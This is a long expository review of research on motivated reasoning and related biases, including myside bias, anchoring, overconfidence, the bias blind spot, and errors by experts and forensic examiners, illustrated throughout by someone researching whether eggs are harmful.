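In four experiments with 4,010 people, Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, looked for a better benchmark. They asked some people to rate a study's methods before learning its results, and others to rate the same methods afterwards. Any difference between the two groups' ratings shows the effect of knowing the results.

In one of the experiments described in Celniker's dissertation, 466 people read about an invented study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states. Only one state in each pair had the death penalty, and in eight pairs that state had fewer murders. Participants first said how much they supported the death penalty and how well they thought it deterred violent crime. They then answered eight questions about the study's quality, such as whether ten pairs of states was an appropriate sample.

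Among people who rated the study before seeing its result, supporters and opponents of the death penalty gave it similar ratings, which rules out the explanation that opponents have less faith in this sort of comparison. Among people who already knew the result, those more in favour of the death penalty rated the study more highly. Opponents who knew the result rated it about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale than opponents who didn't, while supporters' ratings hardly differed between the two groups.

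A second experiment, with 463 people, used a real study that had found that trigger warnings, which are notices telling readers to expect distressing material, made students more anxious. People who supported trigger warnings again rated the study lower if they knew its result, but the effect was much weaker. Across the four experiments, people showed their bias mostly by rating unwelcome research lower, not by rating research they liked higher.

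Celniker and Ditto report that preferences and prior beliefs each had their own effect on how people rated evidence. The two were hard to separate in the first two experiments, because people who favoured the policy also tended to think it worked (*r* = 0.72 and 0.62). When Celniker put both in the same analysis, only the belief that the death penalty deters crime had a clear effect in the first experiment, and only support for trigger warnings did in the second.

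The claim of separate effects also has a statistical problem. Each experiment measured belief in the policy's effectiveness with a single question, which can capture a belief only roughly. If someone's support for the death penalty partly reflects how strongly she thinks it works, her support will seem to have a separate effect even if only her beliefs matter.

The rival account can explain some of the difference between the groups, since the believer in the egg example also thinks less of the study once she knows what it found. Celniker replies that the questions were specific, and that whether ten pairs of states are enough doesn't depend on the result. This is a strong point against anyone who changes her mind about the sample size after seeing the result. But two of the eight questions asked more generally how helpful the data were and how valid the results would be, and the main analysis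 averaged all eight, so part of the effect could be reasonable doubt.

### Reading a table about guns

Researchers can give people a problem with a right answer instead of asking for their opinions about quality. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The largest number makes the cream look effective, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of non-users.

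People who were good with numbers did better on this version. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and numerical skill helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics. As a result, the answers of the most numerate participants were more politically divided than those of the least numerate. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy, meaning that people use their numerical skill to avoid an answer they dislike but accept a first impression that they like.

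Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant found a similar pattern in 2020 with figures about climate change. But a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 found little or no sign that numeracy makes people more partisan, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The claim that numeracy makes partisanship worse is therefore doubtful, but the simpler finding that people misread figures that go against their politics doesn't depend on it. In the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, the effect of politics on how people read the figures in the gun experiment was 0.21, but it came almost entirely from conservatives (0.35, compared with 0.07 for liberals).

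Even when a problem has a right answer, we can't tell from people's mistakes why they made them. In 2020, Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand criticized such experiments in general because experimenters can randomly assign which result a person sees, but not her politics. Republicans and Democrats differ in what they think is true about guns as well as in what they would like to be true, so a table that goes against someone's politics usually contradicts her beliefs too. Someone who is certain that gun bans increase crime has a reason to recheck the arithmetic if it seems to show the opposite, just as an accountant would recheck a surprising total. Someone who finds the table confusing may fall back on what she already thinks.

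One way around this problem is to study new issues on which people have no real prior beliefs. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project expects politically motivated reasoning to divide partisans even on these issues. If political groups judge the evidence on such an issue differently, their existing beliefs about it can't be the reason.

### Giving people a side at random

Researchers can go further and assign the motive itself. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026) reports two experiments that randomly assigned new identities to 1,411 American adults. The groups didn't differ in what they knew beforehand, but people accepted claims that suited their new identity more readily than claims that didn't. Differences in prior knowledge can't explain this, so it is among the clearest evidence that motive matters.

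Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order of evidence, which shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief. If loyalty to a party colours how people read an argument, it should do so more when they know the party's position before they read. Little and Nunnari asked 1,500 Democrats and Republicans to judge real American ballot proposals that had supporters in both parties. For each proposal, participants saw two things in random order: some politicians who supported or opposed it, and a reason to vote for or against it.

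People in the experiment behaved in ways that many researchers would call biased. They rated reasons that agreed with their initial leaning about 10 points higher out of 100. They were also 12 points more likely to vote for a proposal when they saw that their own party backed it than when they saw that the other party did, twice the effect of reading a reason for it rather than against it. But it made no difference whether they learned about the party before or after reading the reason, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect of the order. People seem to have treated their party's support as a useful hint, without letting it change how they read everything else. However, the proposals were fairly obscure, and people may be less fair-minded about issues they already care about.

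In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus for being persuasive. The two sides ended up 7 points apart on how likely they were to vote for the proposal when people learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12 points apart when they knew it before they began reading. The extra 5 points are hard to explain without motive, because people in both conditions read the same kinds of information and had the same task. About half of this extra gap appeared while people were reading, before they wrote anything.

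Their motive is less clear. They needed material for an argument, so they may have paid more attention to whatever was useful and formed their opinions from that, without wanting the proposal to be good or bad. This is milder than rejecting a fact because it is painful, but it could easily affect someone who reads about eggs to win an argument with her doctor.

The evidence is mixed on whether unpleasant feelings make people reject facts. Ditto and colleagues cite earlier experiments of their own in which emotional reactions accounted for people's harsher judgement of unwelcome information. But Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, asked 141 students to rate arguments about animal testing or the death penalty. The students preferred arguments on their own side, but how much they cared about the issue had no effect on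 their ratings beyond that of their opinions. The paper's abstract suggests that caring did have an effect, but its analysis doesn't support this. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, describes a newer study in which techniques for managing emotions did not reduce partisan rejection of fact-checks.

Motive clearly has some effect on how people judge evidence, but a smaller one than the classic experiments suggest. Those experiments counted every difference in people's ratings as bias, though much of it could come from people reasoning sensibly from different prior beliefs. Motive still had an effect when researchers controlled what people knew or read, most clearly when people had a side to defend. Nobody has shown how much motive contributes when people read alone with no side to argue.

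Nearly all of these tests would miss one kind of motivated reasoning. If the egg eater came to think that eggs are harmless because she wanted to, but has weighed every study fairly since, her answers will look the same as those of someone who began with good reasons. Little and Nunnari think that no experiment is likely to detect this. They also think it is less harmful in the long run, because people who weigh new evidence fairly should eventually agree, however they formed their first opinions.

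## What other errors affect people researching alone, and can they notice them?

People researching alone can make mistakes even when they have no belief to protect. They may give too much weight to the first thing they read, stop too soon, mistake a familiar claim for a well-supported one, or feel surer than they should. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) interpret the popular slogan as a call to answer questions without depending on other people's answers. Anyone who does this also has to catch their own mistakes, but people are poor judges of how much they know and how biased they are.

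### First impressions and stopping early

People's numerical estimates drift towards the first number they considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave two groups of Canadians and Americans (404 people in total) different starting numbers, and the groups' estimates averaged about 190 and about 845 (*d* = 1.40). Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced larger effects than the original experiment.

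Some of this is sensible, since a person with no idea how high Everest is may take the number in the question as a hint. But if the first article the egg eater opens says that daily eggs raise the risk of heart disease by 30%, that figure deserves no more weight than an equally good one in the fifth article. Order also matters for yes-or-no questions. For example, people watching coloured chips kept favouring the urn that the early chips had suggested.

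The first few sources matter even more if she stops before the fifth. Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien's *People Use Less Information Than They Think to Make Up Their Minds* (2018) reported seven studies comparing how much information people expected to need with how much they used. In one, people expected to look at about 16 paintings in an unfamiliar style before deciding whether they liked it, but those who looked at the paintings decided after three or four. Liking a painting is a matter of taste, so the study doesn't show whether they stopped too soon, but it suggests that people who plan to read widely may not do so.

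Choosing when to stop reading can also slant the evidence someone collects. Suppose that articles about eggs are evenly split, and that the egg eater stops as soon as she has read more reassuring articles than worrying ones, or after five articles. She will end up with a reassuring majority 69% of the time, and half the time she will stop after one article. If she always read five, she would get a reassuring majority 50% of the time. Her rule does little harm if she remembers that the reassuring articles led by only one, which is weak evidence, but it misleads her if she remembers only that most of what she read was reassuring.

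### Hearing a claim twice

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr tested this in *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), a registered report. They showed people trivia statements, then asked them to rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones immediately, and a day, a week and a month later. Across 567 people, the average rating was 4.52 out of 7 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The effect was largest immediately and shrank over time, but it was still there after a month.

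In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the facts that contradicted them. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

Repetition is sometimes evidence, as when three research groups independently find that eggs are harmless. Pages that copy one another, like the stories that fill data voids, add almost no evidence but make a claim feel just as familiar. To tell the difference, someone researching eggs has to check where each page got its claim.

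### Confidence and accuracy

Someone is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that 90% of the answers she is 90% sure of are correct. The table shows invented results for a person who answers 100 true-or-false questions and says how sure she is of each answer.

| Her confidence | Number of answers | Right, if well calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
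| 70% | 30 | 21 | 19 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 69 |

Of the 30 answers she was 90% sure of, she got 23 right, which is 77%. She was wrong about three of the 20 answers she considered certain. Overall she expected 78 right answers and got 69, so she is overconfident by nine percentage points.

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people answering general-knowledge questions were consistently overconfident, and trusted their confidence ratings enough to bet money on them. Critics suspected that researchers had picked unusually tricky questions. A 2000 review by Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson largely supported this, finding that overconfidence nearly vanished in studies that sampled questions at random from a subject. People researching alone may still be overconfident, because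 they tend to look up questions that are confusing or disputed.

Searching can raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, students answered health questions before and after using a search engine that returned documents from reputable medical sources. The share of right answers rose from 61% to 82%, while the share of answers they felt confident or very confident about rose from roughly 59% to 93%. Students were confident in 55% of their wrong answers before searching and 82% afterwards, which left them little reason to check those answers again.

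### Finding an answer and knowing it

Searching the web may also lead people to overestimate their own understanding. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments. Some people searched the web for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without looking anything up. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

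Later studies have only partly supported them. In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Seeing a list of search results with short previews before reading was enough to produce the effect. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews make the page seem familiar when people reach it. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that getting answers instantly also raised people's confidence in their own knowledge, even on unrelated topics.

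Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching online affects how people judge their own knowledge. In an experiment with 184 people, Stephanie Pieschl found that those using the internet overestimated how well they could answer the questions they were searching for, but the effect did not carry over to later, unrelated questions.

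*An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022) tested how well people judge the answers they write with the internet's help. The study gave 166 people up to 15 minutes to write each explanation, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. Two raters who didn't know which explanations were written with the internet scored them from 0 to 7. After writing, people's confidence (from 1 to 7) exceeded their scores by 0.55 points with the internet and 0.25 without. This difference is small (*d* = 0.16), and it is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the internet makes people less overconfident.

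People judged their own answers more accurately when Mattes and Pieschl showed them the guide that the raters would use. One level of the guide described an answer that lists the parts of a process without explaining how they affect each other. People may therefore overrate an explanation because they hold it to a lower standard than an expert would. The same low standard would lead them to stop reading too soon.

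Experiments by Adrian Ward point to another way to reduce the effect. In the first, summarised by the British Psychological Society (BPS), people who answered ten general-knowledge questions with Google's help became more confident in their own memory than people who answered unaided. In a later one, described in PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, people who had to write down their own answers before searching were less confident in their abilities and expected to do worse on a future test. Writing an answer first shows people how much they knew before searching.

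Fisher's effect probably exists, but it seems small and unreliable, especially on subjects that people haven't just looked up. There is stronger evidence that people overrate an answer they have just found by searching.

### Do the least able know it?

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning (who later studied "do your own research") gave Cornell students tests of logic, grammar and humour. On average, the bottom quarter did better than only 12% of the group but guessed that they had done better than 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students misjudged themselves because recognising a good answer takes the same skills as giving one.

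People often exaggerate this finding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites the 62nd percentile and concludes that the students least capable of learning effectively are the most confident in their approaches. But in Kruger and Dunning's data, the top quarter underrated themselves but still gave themselves higher ratings than the bottom quarter did.

Critics argue that much of the pattern would appear even if the weakest students had no special difficulty judging themselves. Suppose everyone, whatever their score, guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate by 48 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, will underestimate by 28. A graph of the results would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though everyone is equally ignorant of their rank. Luck adds to the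 effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and will seem to overestimate if they rate themselves on their usual performance.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to remove these artefacts in 2020, using the intelligence scores and self-ratings of 929 people. They found little sign that less intelligent people were worse at judging themselves. The following year, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Tom Griffiths repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic studies with thousands of people. In the model that fitted best, low scorers were somewhat worse at telling whether they had answered correctly. So the original explanation may be partly right, but it accounts for much less of Kruger and Dunning's graph than they thought.

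The critics' explanation is no more reassuring for someone working alone. It works only because people's estimates of their rank depend so little on how well they did. If the egg eater feels that she is better than most people at reading medical studies, that feeling is very weak evidence that she is.

### The bias blind spot

People also misjudge how biased they are. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described eight biases to people, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, and found that they rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, part of an online record of replications, lists one replication, by Chandrashekar and colleagues in 2021, which found a large effect (*d* = 1.00). The original study found no such effect for ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination, while the replication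 found a much smaller one (*d* = 0.34).

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a scale to measure how much less biased people think they are than others. People read descriptions of 14 biases and rate from 1 to 7 how much they and the average American show each one. The score is the average gap between the two ratings. Among 661 Americans, the average score was 1.48 points, and 85% had a clear blind spot. Only one person rated themselves as clearly more biased than average. Scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between tests eight days apart.

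A blind spot in a group means that some of its members are mistaken, since most people can't be less biased than most people. But any one person who claims to be less biased than average may be right. Researchers have compared people's ratings with how biased they actually are and found almost no connection. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people a set of decision-making tests and found no reliable link between their scores and the size of their blind spot. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested government risk analysts and master's students for confirmation bias. The blind spot didn't predict how much of it people showed in either group (*r* no higher than 0.09). Mandel and colleagues tested people on six biases and found a link for only one, the tendency to think well of attractive people. So the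 egg eater's belief that she is fairly objective is no evidence either way. Intelligence doesn't clearly shrink the blind spot.

Pronin and her colleagues think the cause is introspection. When people wonder whether they are biased, they look inward for signs of it, such as a memory of wanting a particular answer. Bias usually leaves no such signs, so they find none and conclude that they were fair. They can't look inside other people's heads, so they judge others by their behavior, which often shows bias. This would explain why people admit more readily to procrastinating, which they can see themselves doing.

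The evidence for this explanation is thin. In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues found only a weak version of this pattern. People in their experiment said they relied mostly on general behaviour in both cases, and how much they favoured introspection for themselves explained about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. But both studies asked people to report how they had reached their judgements, and if the theory is right, people aren't good at that.

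Mandel and colleagues suggest that the blind spot may come largely from the questionnaire. Participants read that psychologists have shown that people have some bias, and then rate the average person. A high rating for the average person just repeats what they have read, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. In the first of two experiments, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and only 50% rated themselves above it. One of the questionnaire's 14 descriptions of biases supports this view. It defines confirmation bias as believing more strongly after seeing contrary evidence, which later experiments have found to be rare. Participants who denied doing this were probably right, and their high ratings of other people reflected what they had read.

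This may mean that the blind spot is smaller than the questionnaires suggest, but people's ratings of themselves would still be a poor guide to how biased they are. Scopelliti and colleagues also found that people with larger blind spots took less notice of other people's advice and gained less from training against bias, so the scale probably measures more than how people read a questionnaire.

Advice to "be aware of your biases" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Someone who follows it by examining her thoughts will probably find good reasons for everything she believes, and may feel reassured. Telling people about a specific bias doesn't seem to help much either. Mandel and colleagues told participants that 70% to 80% of people rate themselves as better than average, then asked how an objective measure would compare with their own self-ratings. Only 19% thought they had rated themselves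 too high, while 58% thought their ratings were accurate and 22% thought they were too low.

The egg eater would learn more by judging herself by her actions, as she judges other people. She can't tell by introspection whether she was harder on the study that found harm, but her browser history will show whether she looked up who funded that study and not who funded the reassuring one.

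## Are intelligent people and experts less biased?

Someone who can't detect her own bias might still hope that intelligence or training in a field protects her from much of it. Psychologists test the first idea by comparing people's scores on tests of intelligence or reasoning, which they call cognitive ability, with how much bias the same people show. Testing the second requires watching experts judge the kind of material they judge at work.

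### Intelligence and myside bias

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have done much of the research on whether intelligent people are less biased, often by measuring myside bias. They have found that intelligent people show about as much myside bias as anyone else.

In a 2003 experiment, Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of their university education. Most wrote more arguments for their own side, and the imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability. In later experiments, students graded other people's reasoning about abortion, and those who scored high on cognitive ability favoured their own side as much as low scorers did. Stanovich and West also examined 15 beliefs on which people's answers tended to suit their own habits or loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept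 that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among students with higher ability on any of the 15 beliefs.

In another experiment, some volunteers read that a particular German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and that the United States might ban it. Others read the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and a possible ban in Germany. About 78% of the first group wanted the ban, compared with 51% of the second, and the gap was unrelated to intelligence. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because the German car was unnamed and many of the second group probably knew the Ford Explorer.

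This research could have missed a real connection between ability and bias. Nearly all the volunteers were university students, whose abilities cover a fairly narrow range, and a bias score based on a few answers is noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Newer studies have reduced both problems by using broader samples and longer tests.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, showed 80 political headlines, half of them true, to 274 American Democrats and Republicans. They measured how well people told true headlines from false ones and, separately, how much more readily people accepted headlines that suited their party. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball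 costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

People who did well on this test were better at telling true headlines from false ones (*r* = 0.30), but they were no less partisan. The correlation between test scores and partisan bias was 0.11, which could be due to chance and, if real, would mean that more reflective people were slightly more biased. Correcting for noise in the two tests would raise it only to about 0.14. People who said they were willing to consider evidence against their own views were also no less partisan, after the researchers controlled for party. A second study, on claims about COVID-19 vaccines, also found no trait that was reliably associated with myside bias.

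Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tested 1,359 Germans, recruited to resemble the population in education, age, gender and voting. Participants judged 20 statements about climate and about migration and crime. Half had a correct answer that suited the left, and half had one that suited the right. The study measured each participant's bias as the difference in how well they did on the two halves. The size of this bias was unrelated to education (*r* = 0.01), and people who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (*r* = 0.15).

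These results don't fit well with two popular theories. One is that people are biased because they don't think hard enough, so those who think more should be less biased. The other is that skilled reasoners use their skills to defend their side, as in Kahan's motivated numeracy, so they should be clearly more biased. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, which is little support for the second theory and none for the first.

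The findings are mixed. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* reports that students who already knew more about a subject divided their attention more evenly between the two sides while reading, and wrote more balanced arguments afterwards. This result concerns knowledge, which may affect bias differently than intelligence does. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes the findings on analytic thinking as contradictory. The best current estimate is that intelligence has little or no effect on myside bias, at least when people haven't been told to guard against it.

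### Errors that intelligence does reduce

Intelligence helps with many other problems. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) report that it correlates at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on probability and scientific reasoning tasks. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance, so many intelligent people still do badly.

In an earlier paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. One was the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. But people with higher ability avoided some other biases more often. One is belief bias, which means judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Another is choosing the cards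 that match the rule in Wason's four-card puzzle.

Which biases are weaker in more able people depends partly on the experiment. Stanovich and West had found no link between cognitive ability and anchoring, but Mandel and colleagues found that more able people were less swayed by the starting number. They were also less prone to belief bias and to judging a decision by how it turned out, but ability made no difference to the two social biases tested.

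Stanovich, West and Toplak think that ability helps when people know they need to set their opinions aside. For example, the argument "Everything that people smoke is good for the health; people smoke cigarettes; so cigarettes are good for the health" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. Researchers who use such arguments tell volunteers to assume that the premises are true, and more able people are better at doing so. Nobody told the students who graded arguments about abortion to ignore their own views, and the more able students were no more likely to think of it. Someone who eats eggs isn't told to ignore her views when she reads about eggs either.

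Some recent research makes intelligence look more important. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes Timothy Bates's 2025 analysis of data from 1,570 Australian twins, which found that one general mental ability explained both their intelligence scores and their cognitive reflection scores. Bates concluded that irrationality is close to being another measure of low intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) had found a looser connection among 331 people, with a correlation of 0.54 between general rationality and general intelligence. *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025) reports that people with higher IQs have more accurate expectations about how long they will live.

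These findings don't contradict the research on myside bias, because cognitive reflection questions, like the bat and ball problem, don't involve opinions that people want to defend. The findings do suggest that Stanovich and West overstated their case if they meant that intelligence tests miss rational thinking in general. Intelligent people should make fewer mistakes in working out what a study of eggs implies, but they may be just as inclined as other people to check only the studies they dislike.

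### Clever people and the bias blind spot

In 2012, West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich compared students' blind spots about their own biases with several measures of ability and thinking style, including self-reported admission test scores. Students who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots.

Press coverage turned this into a claim that smart people are more biased, or more stupid. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues had said most biases become weaker as ability rises. The finding the press reported concerned only what people think about their own bias.

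The finding has had mixed support. Scopelliti and colleagues found no link between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a slightly negative one with mathematics scores. Mandel and colleagues gave people a reasoning test instead of asking for their past scores, and found a correlation of 0.20 with the blind spot in each of two samples, of 653 and 404 people. The correlation arose because people who scored higher rated themselves as less biased in the first sample and rated other people as more biased in the second.

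People's ratings of themselves are a poor guide to how biased they are, though more intelligent people might be right that they are less biased than average. The blind spot grows slightly with intelligence, so it makes intelligent people a little too confident in their own fairness.

### Fingerprints and diagnoses

Unlike clever amateurs, experts have seen thousands of cases, but this experience does not necessarily remove bias. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron showed five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each. They said it was the pair that had led the FBI to wrongly link an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and told the examiners to ignore this and judge the prints themselves. In fact each pair came from an old case in which the same examiner had declared a match. Only one of the five declared a match again. Three said the prints came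 from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Each examiner served as their own comparison, so differences in skill can't explain the result. But the study had only five participants, and the suggestion was unusually strong. In a follow-up, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners 48 old comparisons in total, half of them with misleading but more routine information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time. The examiners reversed four of the 24 decisions that came with misleading information and two of the 24 that came with none. The difference is too small to separate bias from ordinary inconsistency, though the inconsistency is itself a concern.

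DNA evidence also requires judgement when a sample mixes several people's DNA. In a rape case in the American state of Georgia, analysts who knew that another man had accused a suspect as part of a plea bargain concluded that they could not exclude the suspect. Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other examiners without this background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

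An examiner who knows about a confession might reasonably believe that a match is more likely, but this causes a problem when somebody else combines the evidence. Suppose a jury puts the odds that a man is guilty at 1 to 4 before hearing about his confession and at 2 to 1 afterward, and the fingerprint is too smudged to show anything. The jury should be 67% sure that he is guilty. But the examiner has heard about the confession, sees a match in the smudge, and testifies to it. If the jurors think a match is ten times as likely if the man is guilty than if he is innocent, they raise the odds to 20 to 1, or 95%. They have unknowingly counted the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner.

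Forensic experts show a version of the bias blind spot. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which examiners saw bias as a problem for others but much less so in their own work. In one survey of 403 examiners, by Jeff Kukucka and colleagues, 71% thought bias was a concern for forensic science as a whole, and 26% thought it affected their own judgements.

Doctors have a related problem, because the first explanation they hear can shape what they look for. Dan Ly, Paul Shekelle and Zirui Song (2023) studied 108,019 visits to American veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill. Doctors tested about 13% of all the patients for a clot, but the rate was 4.6 percentage points lower when the note written on arrival, before the doctor saw the patient, mentioned heart failure.

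All these patients had heart failure, and over the next 30 days the two groups had clots about equally often. The note seems to have led doctors to test less without being evidence against a clot. But nobody assigned the notes at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

In a 2011 experiment, Rosmarie Mendel and colleagues gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a case that first looked like depression but was really Alzheimer's disease. After making a preliminary diagnosis, participants could choose which further information to read. About 13% of the psychiatrists and 25% of the students mostly chose information that supported their first diagnosis. Of the psychiatrists who did so, 70% reached a wrong final diagnosis, compared with 27% of those who mostly looked for contrary information.

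That 70% is a rough figure because it comes from only about ten psychiatrists. The gap between psychiatrists and students could also be due to chance. If it is real, experience halved the share of people who searched one-sidedly, but the psychiatrists who still did usually got the answer wrong. Even among psychiatrists who searched in a balanced way, 47% got the answer wrong, so many mistakes had other causes.

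### Researchers with the same data

In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams of social scientists used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for government welfare programmes. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About 25% of the models showed that immigration clearly reduced support, 17% showed that it clearly increased support, and 58% showed no clear effect.

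To explain the spread, the organisers recorded every choice they could identify in how each team had handled the data, but these choices left more than 95% of the variation in results unexplained. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained hardly any of it. An earlier project led by Raphael Silberzahn had come to a similar conclusion. Its 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, and neither the analysts' expectations nor their expertise readily explained the difference.

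George Borjas and Breznau re-examined the immigration project in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, first circulated in 2024. Before seeing the data, the project's researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be looser or stricter. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. The difference seems to have come from their choices of model. Reviewers who scored the methods without knowing the results gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side.

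The two analyses are less contradictory than they look, because a team's politics can shift its average result while explaining very little of the total spread in results. Borjas and Breznau did their analysis after the first one was public and could group the teams in many ways, so the bias they describe could have affected their own finding. Their analysis also can't show whether researchers were influenced by what they wanted to find or by what they expected.

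For a reader, the spread matters more than the politics. An ordinary journal article reports one team's work, so readers can't see what the other 72 would have found. A study of eggs involves just as many choices, such as how to account for the possibility that people who eat a lot of eggs also smoke more or eat more bacon. Even if every author is fair, a single study deserves less weight than its statistics suggest.

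### Forecasts, and when to trust an expert's intuition

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so no one can say which teams were right. Forecasts are easier to check. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying much the same.

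In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts' forecasts were hardly better than giving each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists were not noticeably better than well-read people from other fields. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so knowledge helped, but a modest amount gave most of the benefit.

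How the experts thought mattered more than their credentials. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The second group did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own speciality, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to make a favoured story convincing. Many experts who were wrong changed their beliefs less than their own earlier statements implied they should. Some said they had nearly been right, or that their prediction would still come true.

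Tetlock's results are easy to exaggerate. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Tetlock deliberately left out easy questions, on which experts would most clearly beat the general public. An expert who can't predict next decade's wars may still know which countries have nuclear weapons, and most questions people look up are more like the one about nuclear weapons.

Experts in some other fields have excellent judgement. Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly, often without being able to say how, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The field must be regular enough to have reliable signs to learn, and the expert must have had long practice with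 prompt, clear feedback. They also concluded that the expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

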